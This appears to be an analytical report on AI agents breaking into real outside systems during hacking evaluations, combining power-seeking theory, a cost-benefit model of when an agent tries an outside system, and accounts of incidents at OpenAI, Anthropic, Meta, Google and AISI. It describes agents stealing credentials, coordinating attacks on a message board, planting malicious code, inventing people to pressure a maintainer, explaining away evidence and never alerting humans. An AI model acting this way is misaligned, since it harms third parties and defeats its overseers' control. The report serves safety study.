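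In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) accepts that power can be useful but denies that the theorems show agents would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A theorem would have to show that agents almost entirely lack such scruples to support the fear of a takeover. Thorstad thinks Benson-Tilsen and Soares mainly show that an agent will treat badly what it doesn't care about, which he finds unsurprising. Designers also choose how much their agent cares about each region, so they could make it care a lot about the region where people live.

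Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this point about designers. They note that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs a separate argument, because the theorems don't establish it.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power helps with many goals, but thinks it might not be much use for prediction, because it isn't always possible to rank an agent's options by how much power they give. Thorstad (2026) maintains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that no leading defence of the instrumental convergence thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the fear of human disempowerment.

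The critics seem to be right that the theorems don't show that catastrophe is likely. But Thorstad's bank example also shows how much the outcome depends on an agent's scruples, and it takes a far smaller lapse of scruples to copy a stranger's files than to overthrow humanity. Thorstad suggests, among other safeguards, having agents ignore any action that people would probably judge catastrophic, but an agent could follow that rule and still break into a company's systems to get a test file.

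### Wanting one item

The threat in this report requires only an agent that wants a particular item because it needs that item for its task. Such an agent may lose interest once it has the item. The agent does not have to want power in general, which would mean wanting things that help with almost any goal, and it might then want more of them without limit.

This claim is weaker, and most of Gallow's argument does not apply to it. Gallow asks what Sia would do if nobody knew anything about her desires. In the July attack, people knew what test the agents were taking and could read much of their reasoning, so there is no need to average over every possible desire. If we change the milk example so that the only milk is in a locked shop, Sia has a reason to want the key, though she still has no use for a pile of resources.

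The weaker claim doesn't require different agents to want the same things either. One might want a protein file and another a record of old test runs. The thesis is more useful for predicting what they will want along the way, since a password or an internet connection helps with many searches. Stepping stones may therefore be easier to predict than holders, at least when they give access to many other systems.

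But having a use for an item only gives the agent a reason to want it. Gallow's point about costs and alternatives still applies, so the agent also has to think that getting the item is worth the trouble.

### When is it worth trying a system?

The following example uses invented numbers. An agent gets a reward, R, if it passes its task. It estimates its chance of passing as p0 without a certain item and p1 with it. It also estimates a chance q that an outside system holds the item, and a chance s that it could get in and take the item if it is there. Trying takes an amount c of time and effort. The agent also gives staying in scope a weight of b, in the same units as R.

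If the agent doesn't try, it can expect a reward of p0·R. If it does try, it has a q·s chance of getting the item, which would raise its expected reward by (p1 − p0)·R. It bears the costs c and b whether or not it succeeds. Trying is therefore better than not trying if:

q·s·(p1 − p0)·R > c + b

Let q = 0.1, s = 0.5, p0 = 0, p1 = 0.8 and R = 100. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 4. If c = 1 and b = 0, the agent goes ahead, even though it has only a 5% chance of getting the item. If b = 10, it refrains, because b + c = 11, which is more than the expected gain. With c = 1, any b above 3 would stop it.

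The table shows what happens if some of the numbers change.

| Change from the first case (c = 1, b = 0) | Expected gain | c + b | Does the agent try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| The agent can probably pass unaided (p0 = 0.75) | 0.25 | 1 | No |
| The system is an unlikely place for the item (q = 0.01) | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| The system is hard to enter (s = 0.05) | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| The agent cares about scope (b = 10) | 4 | 11 | No |
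| The agent cares about scope, but three agents benefit | 12 | 11 | Yes |

An impossible task is dangerous in this model because p0 is zero, so the difference between p1 and p0 is as large as it can be for a given p1. All four probabilities are the agent's own estimates and can be wrong. The July agents thought they needed to learn about a check that didn't exist, so the information they sought was worth much less than they believed.

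The inequality compares trying a system only with leaving it alone. A rational agent would also consider other options, such as searching public sources, asking the owner or trying another system, and choose the one with the best expected result. Breaking in therefore becomes more likely as legitimate options run out.

### Where the victim's importance comes in

The gain on the left side of the inequality depends on the agent's task, where it thinks the item is and how easily it could get in. It doesn't include harm to the victim or to anyone who depends on the victim, and c covers only the agent's own time and effort. So if a hospital and a hobby forum are equally likely to hold the item and equally easy to enter, an agent with b = 0 has the same reason to try either.

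The victim's importance to society can affect the agent's choice only through b. Suppose b is 1 for the forum and 10 for the hospital because the agent cares about patients. With the numbers above, the agent would try the forum and leave the hospital alone. An agent that objects equally to every breach of scope would have the same b for both, so it would give the hospital no extra protection. Even an agent that cares about patients protects them only if it realises that the system belongs to a hospital and foresees the harm.

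Importance can affect the other terms indirectly. A hospital may have better security than a forum because its managers or regulators know how much harm a failure would do. That security would lower s and raise c, but only to the extent that people built it well.

The same reasoning applies to stepping stones. Suppose the agent in the earlier example has only a 0.05 chance of getting into the museum that keeps the poet's letters without a password. Its expected gain from trying is 0.4, less than the cost of 1, so it leaves the museum alone. A password that raises the chance to 0.5 would make trying worth 4 − 1 = 3. If the agent has an even chance of stealing that password from the museum's ticket firm, the attempt has an expected value of 1.5, so an agent with b = 0 would attack the firm if doing so cost less than that.

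### When many agents share the result

If n agents can use the same item, and the agent that goes after it values their success as much as its own, the condition becomes:

n·q·s·(p1 − p0)·R > c + b

The possible gain grows with every agent that could use the item, but one agent can do the work and bear the costs for all of them. In the example with b = 10, a single agent refrains because its expected gain of 4 is less than the total cost of 11. With three agents the gain is 12, which exceeds the cost. Far more than three agents shared the July message board, although they were working on different tasks and may not have needed the same information.

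Sharing doesn't increase the gain for every kind of agent, since one that cares only about its own result might prefer to wait for another to take the risk. But sharing can still make an attack more likely by making it easier to join. Once one agent has found a way in and told the others, their s goes up and their c goes down. This would help explain why so many agents joined the July attack once somebody had found a way in. They may also have joined because seeing others do it lowered their b, and the numbers alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

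### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality assumes an agent that maximises expected reward, but trained models don't necessarily do this. Thorstad (2024) points out that what training rewards can differ from what a system learns to pursue internally. A model may keep habits that usually earned reward in training, even when they no longer do. It may also never generate a plan that involves the outside system, or it may settle for the first plan that seems good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise warn that their results may have little bearing on which strategies a limited agent would find. The inequality is therefore more useful for identifying which changes would make an attack more or less attractive than for calculating how likely an attack is.

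Treating b as a finite number also assumes that the agent would leave its scope for a large enough reward. Some agents might treat scope as a rule that no reward can outweigh. For them b is effectively infinite, and they would stay within scope however valuable the item or large the group of agents.

A real agent's b may also depend on the situation. It could be lower when the task itself involves hacking, when other agents are already taking part, or when the agent thinks the system is part of the test. It may also differ between two ways of reaching the same file. The agent that vetoed emailing a dataset's owner in July apparently also opened the way into Hugging Face's servers. It seems to have put much more weight on not manipulating a person than on not breaking into a company. Testing how it treats people would therefore have been a poor way to predict how it would treat a stranger's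 computers.

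## What made the agents go outside their assigned task?

OpenAI blames the July attack on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks had no solution, but the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents led them further from their assigned tasks. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour, and the agents ran without the safeguards that its customers' agents have.

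All of these causes may have played a part. If impossible tasks were the main cause, developers could prevent most of the trouble by checking their tests, but if training was the main cause, agents might go outside their tasks even when those tasks are reasonable.

### Tasks with no solution

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built the *ExploitGym* test from 898 weaknesses in real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, the agent gets the faulty program, a description of the fault and an input that triggers it. To read the flag, the agent has to turn these into an *exploit*, an attack that makes the program run the agent's commands with access they shouldn't have.

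*Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* explains that some faults may let an attacker crash a program but do nothing more. Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for every task, so they couldn't be sure which tasks were possible, and they warn in their paper that some are not. According to *Brief notes*, they later estimated by email that 60–70% of the tasks can be solved in the standard set-up, which leaves roughly 270 to 360 that can't.

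In OpenAI's internal testing, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22%. This figure may be lower because OpenAI's version of the test had no judge. Wang and colleagues count a success only if an AI model acting as judge finds that the agent used the intended fault. Without that check, an agent could presumably pass an "impossible" task by using some other fault. Some of the 198 tasks may also be possible but very hard.

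These 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. No other proposed cause has such clear numerical evidence.

But an impossible task wasn't enough to make an agent use the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if there were only 20,000, an even spread over the tasks would have given about 4,400 of them an unsolved one. Only about 1,200 agents used the board.

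An agent can also give up. When Wang and colleagues tested other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had decided a fault was unusable. Opus 4.7 used an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed for each task. It solved only 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, so it probably gave up on some that it could have solved.

Other models looked for another way to complete their tasks. GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 tasks but used the intended fault in only 120 of them. Usually, the agents came across an easier fault while studying the intended one. In rarer cases, they concluded that the intended fault was useless and looked for new ones. Looking for a new fault is a much smaller step than attacking another company, but it follows from the same conclusion the July agents reached.

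The subject of the test probably also affected where the agents went next. Wijk and colleagues note that agents working on a fault in existing software often think of downloading other versions of it or looking for published exploits. At OpenAI, that led them to the package repository, where the message board was.

### Agents that didn't give up

OpenAI had trained its research model to persist because difficult work takes a long time. Wang and colleagues showed the value of persistence by giving two models six hours per task. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour.

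OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on. The share of agents that joined the message board rose with *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model can write while working through a problem. Some agents could use far more reasoning effort than OpenAI's customers can buy. An agent could also be more likely to take part in the board and the attack when its task was harder.

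Since OpenAI chose the effort settings, the pattern is probably not just a result of hard tasks producing long runs. More reasoning may make an agent more willing to break rules, or it may only give the agent more time to come across the board. Even a small, constant tendency to stray adds up over several days. For example, an agent with a hypothetical 1% chance of straying in any hour has about an even chance of straying at least once in 70 hours.

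### What training rewarded

OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many tasks, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more common. If the scorer rewards an attempt that broke the rules, training makes breaking the rules more common too.

OpenAI found cases in which the models involved were rewarded during training for going outside their assigned task. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not read. It found a weakness that gave it access to the original, which it copied exactly. In another, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that it had more control over the machine than anyone had intended, and used that control to change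 the time.

OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. The models were especially likely to probe when a tool or internet connection they expected was missing or broken. Cheating also increased, although most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's earlier versions. Agents sent each other unauthorised messages about as often as before, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the agents picked up the habit of messaging each other while training with an official collaboration tool, then continued it through whatever channel they could find.

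This is good evidence that training contributed, but it doesn't show how much. OpenAI did not compare the run with one in which the scorer never rewarded probing. Some of the increase in probing may have come from the model getting better at it. The tendency also can't be limited to the research prototype, since copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack too.

The training evidence also makes the "confluence" look less rare. OpenAI acknowledges that, with so many training tasks, it is difficult to ensure that every one can be solved as intended. So its models had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake long before July, and had sometimes earned a reward by going outside the task's limits.

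### Did the agents know they were out of scope?

The agents seem to have understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, although being told to hack could have confused them. Their instructions said to use one specific fault and that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model check samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs of what the agents understood. Agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators saw no agent decide that the attack was part of the task.

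Recognising this rarely stopped them. One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to for ethical reasons, but it kept using the stolen credentials.

A third agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Both reasons also appear in other cases. Among the 100 agents with labelled motives, 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Far more wanted information about the scorer, so other agents may have influenced how they pursued that information more than whether they wanted it.

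Some agents risked their own results by running experiments on their test environments that could end their runs, so that others could learn from the outcome. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little time left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. Many of the volunteers already thought the scorer would fail them, so they had less to lose.

Working together made the agents' attack much larger and more capable, but they were willing to go outside their assigned task on their own. The attempt to reach an outside site on May 8 came before they had a message board.

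A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that thought about alerting humans to what was going on, and none that tried. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to report and didn't look for one. One of these wrote, "We can notify? No user". A few took their concerns to the message board and treated the other agents as the authority.

The agents may have gone outside their task partly because they had no user. An agent working for a customer usually has somebody to ask, but one that treats reporting as outside its job could stay silent even with a user present.

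### What the missing safeguards explain

OpenAI had turned off its *classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do. It says the classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. That is true, because they would have blocked the test itself. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of runs before the agent had used any tools, and the remaining runs failed. But this doesn't show whether a classifier would detect an agent leaving its scope during a permitted job.

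After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises systems outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. It used the test to compare the short, generic instructions it gives research models with the *system prompt* (the standing instructions a model receives before any task) and tooling of its products. The system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary results, the product set-up could cut out-of-scope compromises more than 100-fold.

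Clear instructions and different tools can suppress most of the tendency to break out, even in models whose training had sometimes rewarded it. This makes the bare setting a major cause of the July attack and suggests that an ordinary customer's agent is much less likely to break out.

OpenAI published the size of the reduction but not the underlying rates, so it is hard to say how far the likelihood fell in absolute terms. If one agent in ten broke out under the research set-up (an invented figure), a 100-fold cut would leave one in a thousand, or 20 out of 20,000. One such agent can be enough if it shares what it finds, as happened with the Hugging Face credentials in July. OpenAI also changed the prompt and the tooling together, so its result does not show which of them mattered. Many deployed agents use neither, because the companies that build them write their own prompts and tools.

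The models may also have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested. In other research, OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as their developers intend.

### Cheating in other tests

Developers and researchers had reported for more than a year that models cheat in tests, for example by searching for the scorer's code or looking up solutions online. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, measured how common this is in its own hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is out of scope or against the rules.

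All five models that AISI tested for cheating, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat some of the time without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the test software for answers. The article puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI treats its figures as minimums because it used an AI model to find the attempts, and that model may have missed some.

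One case closely resembles the July attack on a small scale. AISI had misconfigured a test so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. The model had no message board or crowd of other agents, which supports the view that an impossible task and a persistent model can be enough for an agent to go outside its assigned task.

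More capable models did not cheat more often in AISI's tests. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, substantially affect how much it cheats. This fits OpenAI's account of its own training runs.

The models in AISI's tests reasoned less openly than the July agents. They often wrote nothing about cheating before they did it, and when AISI asked them afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The July agents' openness made it possible to study their motives, but investigators can't count on it in other cases.

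These tests are limited as evidence about everyday use. AISI says the conditions in another of its hacking evaluations, with internet access on and the developers' classifiers off, do not reflect how the public accesses these models. Hacking tests also ask a model to break into systems, which makes them a likely place to find this behaviour. The rates may be lower in office work or programming.

### Reward hacking or instrumental reasoning?

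OpenAI describes its agents' behavior as reward hacking. The theorists discussed earlier would call obtaining Hugging Face's files an instrumental goal. For most of the July attack, both terms describe the same behavior, because the agents sought the files to try to get a pass they hadn't earned.

Reward hacking and seeking a means to an end can each happen without the other. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model may learn to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without considering how people score it. This is reward hacking without a plan. The agent that asked for a protein file in May seems to have been looking for data its task depended on, and it may well have used the file to do the task honestly. The agent with the social media post also produced the result its task required.

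A scorer that no agent could fool would remove most of the reason to look for its code, but it wouldn't stop an agent from taking a file it needs to do its job properly.

Training probably made the agents inclined to search out of bounds, and reasoning then directed the search. Many agents joined the July attack with vague hopes, which is some evidence of habit, since one would expect this if training had rewarded them for poking around. The agents also planned, choosing where to look by reasoning about who might hold test records.

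This doesn't establish the agents' ultimate goal. One possibility is *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader (the person or program that scores it) will reward. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for a random odd number, but the model answers 4 after reading a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewards even numbers.

To measure this tendency, Højmark and colleagues take two copies of a model and train them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward a certain style of code and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure, called the *grader gap*, is:

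grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

A model that ignores both parties would score about zero, and one that always sides with the grader would score 100 percentage points. As a check, the researchers measured an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after Redwood Research trained it to reward-hack, and its score rose from 33 points to 86.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while the model's preference between other authorities stayed near zero. Honesty followed a similar pattern in a test where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then couldn't finish the task without it. The late version's choice to keep or break its promise depended much more on what it believed the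 grader rewarded than the early version's did.

Højmark and colleagues showed that this kind of training can produce reward-seeking, but they did not test the models behind the July attack. Reward-seeking would explain why the July agents focused so heavily on the scorer, but it doesn't easily explain why some volunteered to risk their own score to help others, unless they were sure they had already failed. Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

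If the July models were reward-seekers, the 100-fold improvement would also be less reassuring. An instruction in the system prompt to stay in bounds might make a model care about scope, or it might only make the model expect to be graded on scope. Models of both kinds would behave the same way in OpenAI's test, but they would behave differently in a long, unsupervised job if they concluded that only the result counted.

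## Did agents in other incidents choose targets the same way?

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spread over six of 141,006 runs, in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations by the time of publication, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

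The search missed some transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to a longer assessment that Anthropic published in September.

All seven runs were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the agent must break into a machine to get the flag stored on it. Irregular, which builds hacking tests for AI developers, made the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

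All these agents were therefore looking for information, as the July agents were. The cases differ in how that search led them to a particular victim.

### The company with the wrong name

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the runs. Its task was to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the email addresses of the users of that company's application, read their chats and deleted an account. At one point it counted 433 users and reasoned that it had to work out which name was the one it had been asked to find.

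The company counts as a holder because the model chose it for information it expected to find there. But the model expected this only because the company's name happened to resemble that of its assigned target. The July agents went to Hugging Face because they thought it might store records of their test, not because of any such resemblance.

In all four runs Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic looked for the cause by replaying part of the run with altered evidence. With nothing altered, the model interacted with the real site in about 69% of replays, mostly just reading from it. A record showing that the business was years old barely changed the rate (67%). A banner on the site refusing permission cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero.

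The model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, but without prompting, it questioned who owned the site or had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic pressed it to say who had given permission, it always admitted that the attack was not allowed.

### Neighbours and open doors

An internal research model lost its target partway through its task because the target machine was set to run for only 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and ran many checks on whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then searched the network addresses around its old target, suspecting that one might hold the flag, and assumed the machines there were other competitors' targets. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control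 script.

This is closer to choosing a victim by where the information sits, although the guess was poor because the model had no evidence about what the neighbouring machines contained. They were candidates because of their position, and which one became the victim seems to have depended on weak security.

The research model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. In July, Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign about its newer models. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the model was told it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone.

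In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit early on, after it had accidentally made its own target unreachable. The command for ending the task didn't work, and the model tried to quit seven more times. Between those attempts, it came across an outside organisation's machine that it could enter, found a password there that gave it administrator control, and read one person's private information. At one point it considered whether a machine like this might hold the flag. But ease of access better explains its choice, because it found the machine open before it had any particular reason to think the flag was there.

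### The victim that came to the agent

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. The model published malicious code on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, expecting its fictional target to install it. PyPI removed the code in under an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that automatically check new software. One company's scanner leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.

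Mythos 5 published the code on PyPI as a step toward another target, and it had no information about the security company at the time. The company became involved only when its own safety check exposed it, so the model did not choose it for the data it stored.

The attempt to use PyPI also led the model to pursue a chain of instrumental goals, much like those the theorists describe, that had nothing to do with the flag's location. It needed an account, which required an email address. To get the address it sought a phone number, and for that it needed money. It tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency before it found another way to register.

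It is unclear whether Mythos 5 truly mistook the real internet for a simulated one. Early on, it wrote that publishing the code on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way about 1% of the time.

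Anthropic also replayed the point where the model committed to its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real increased how often the model said it was or might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. The model went ahead with its plan in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the code by its original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of those replays.

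These results led Anthropic to change its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, it blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The same caution applies to "mistaken identity" as an explanation for any of these cases, since a model biased toward continuing may make the mistake because it allows the model to continue.

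### One test, several AI developers

Models from Meta, Google and OpenAI also left Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, traces the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to the same underlying issue. One of Irregular's tests measured whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. The engineers made up a company name without noticing that it matched a little-known real domain. They gave the models the internal addresses of the simulated target, but in a handful of runs the models went to the real domain instead. That domain lacked several common protections, so most leading models could break into it easily.

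OpenAI (2026) described its case in similar terms. Its model mistook a real website for part of the simulation, exploited a basic weakness, and found credentials that it then used on the same site.

Meta disclosed its incident on August 5. According to a letter to the company from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) summarising the disclosure, Irregular had not blocked internet access, and the Muse Spark 1.1 model exploited a weakness to enter an unnamed organisation. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that the model also changed the victim's internal systems. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective. Meta's first statements did not explain why the model picked that organisation, though Irregular's account suggests that the shared name was the reason.

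Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. In the test, the model had to retrieve information from software run by a fictional company, which again had a real company's name (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

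A shared name doesn't obviously explain why there were three victims. Irregular mentions one run in which a model strayed to a site with a somewhat similar name and picked up credentials that somebody had posted publicly. Something similar may have happened with Gemini. If so, exposed credentials helped determine where it went next.

Google says Gemini stopped once it recognised the companies as real. That would be better behaviour than Opus 4.7's, but Anthropic's research model also stopped at such a point, and replays suggest that this was luck. Without similar replays of Gemini's runs, it is hard to know whether Gemini would usually stop.

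These disclosures are also not independent. Irregular says that different models attacked the same domain, so several developers may have been reporting break-ins at a single website. Opus 4.7 found accounts in the real application that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Four developers' models made a similar mistake, but in the same vendor's tests and partly because of the same badly chosen name.

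### A case with the internet left on deliberately

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident that is harder to explain as confusion over a name. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

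In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The open-source project was not one of the assigned targets and did not resemble them. The agent saw the project as a way to solve the simulated network.

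Some of the prompts contained errors that made the task look impossible to complete within its scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so Mythos 5 may again have reasoned that everything was simulated.

### What selected each victim

| Agent and victim | What selected the victim | How the agent regarded it | After signs that it was real |
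|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents: Hugging Face | Expected location of test records | Real and out of scope | Continued |
| Opus 4.7: company with a similar name | Mistaken identity | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Research model: neighbour of its old target | Guess that the flag was nearby, then ease of access | Another competitor's target | Stopped, after breaking in |
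| Early Opus 4.6: outside machine | Ease of access | Part of the exercise | Briefly had doubts, then continued |
| Mythos 5: security company | Ease of access, after the company ran its code | Simulated, by its own account | Explained them away |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test: real website | Mistaken identity | Part of the exercise | Unclear |
| Muse Spark 1.1: unnamed organisation | Probably mistaken identity | Unclear | Unclear |
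| Gemini: three companies | Mistaken identity and exposed or weak passwords | Apparently part of the exercise | Stopped, according to Google |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test: open-source project | Possible route into the simulated network | Unclear | Unclear |

Nobody instructed an agent to attack any of these victims. Instructions still contributed in the shared-name cases, because the prompt told the model to attack a company and happened to contain a real company's name.

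### Weak containment or fair game?

Most of these incidents can be read as the result of badly sealed tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls them a problem in the evaluation supply chain "rather than four independent model failures". A working barrier to the internet would have prevented every case in Irregular's tests, regardless of the models' tendencies. Smaller fixes might also have worked, such as a unique company name, a clear statement of scope or a command the models could use to give up.

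Irregular also points out that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. That figure doesn't show how often an agent that is stuck and can reach the internet will attack somebody outside the test, because many of the other agents presumably solved the task, ran out of time or never discovered the open connection.

The opposing reading is that all these agents treated any system they could reach as a permitted target. Opus 4.7 took its ability to reach the company from the exercise network as a sign that the company was in scope. The early Opus 4.6 never questioned whether it was allowed to attack the machines it found. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets. A cautious person in the same position would probably have asked someone, or at least seen several hundred real users as a reason to stop.

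Reminders of scope helped only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic inserted a reminder immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

Both readings can be true because they explain different parts of what happened. Poor containment explains how the agents reached real organisations, and coincidences of name and network address explain much of why they reached those particular ones. The fair-game reading explains why the agents didn't stop themselves. In the earlier inequality, b is zero for an agent that assumes every reachable system is in scope.

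The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents from several developers will enter a stranger's system while looking for something, but poor evidence that agents can work out which stranger has it. Of the break-ins in the table, only the one at Hugging Face clearly involved agents that knew the victim was outside their task and chose it for the information they expected to find.

Mistaken identity is in some ways harder for potential victims to prepare for than being targeted for the data they hold. Hugging Face could have known that it hosted test data, but a small company is unlikely to learn that a testing firm has made up a name like its own, or that the machine at the next network address is part of a hacking exercise.

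### Testing the difference

Anthropic has since tested its models in simulated versions of both situations. In one, a capture-the-flag task had no solution within its stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outside party's system or planting malicious software, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake. The rates are hard to apply to real systems because the situation was in fact simulated, and because the automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour.

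The other simulation was a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. An agent could get the flag only by breaking into an imitation Hugging Face and reading a private dataset, and a message board held notes from earlier agents on how to do it. Anthropic tested eight production models, and none of them attacked the imitation company. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward-hack attacked it in 38% of runs.

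This is the most direct test so far of whether other agents would behave as OpenAI's did, and it suggests that attacking a known outsider for information is much less common than attacking a system the agent can pass off as part of the exercise. It also fits OpenAI's finding that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for leaving their tasks. But the simulation left out much of what happened in July, including the hundreds of other agents taking part at the same time, so a score of zero doesn't rule out the same behaviour in a longer run with more agents.

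## How well do agents find routes through test networks?

An agent that wants something from a stranger's system must first reach it, often through other systems. In the earlier inequality, s is the agent's estimate of its chance of getting in and taking the item. The best public evidence of the actual chance comes from *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that people build to practise or measure attack and defence.

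The designers of a range connect machines, such as office computers and servers, and create accounts on them with different levels of access. They give the agent a starting point, often a machine it already controls, and an objective, such as reading a protected file or taking administrator control of one part of the network. Reaching the objective usually takes several steps. For example, the agent may need a password from one machine to log in to an account on another.

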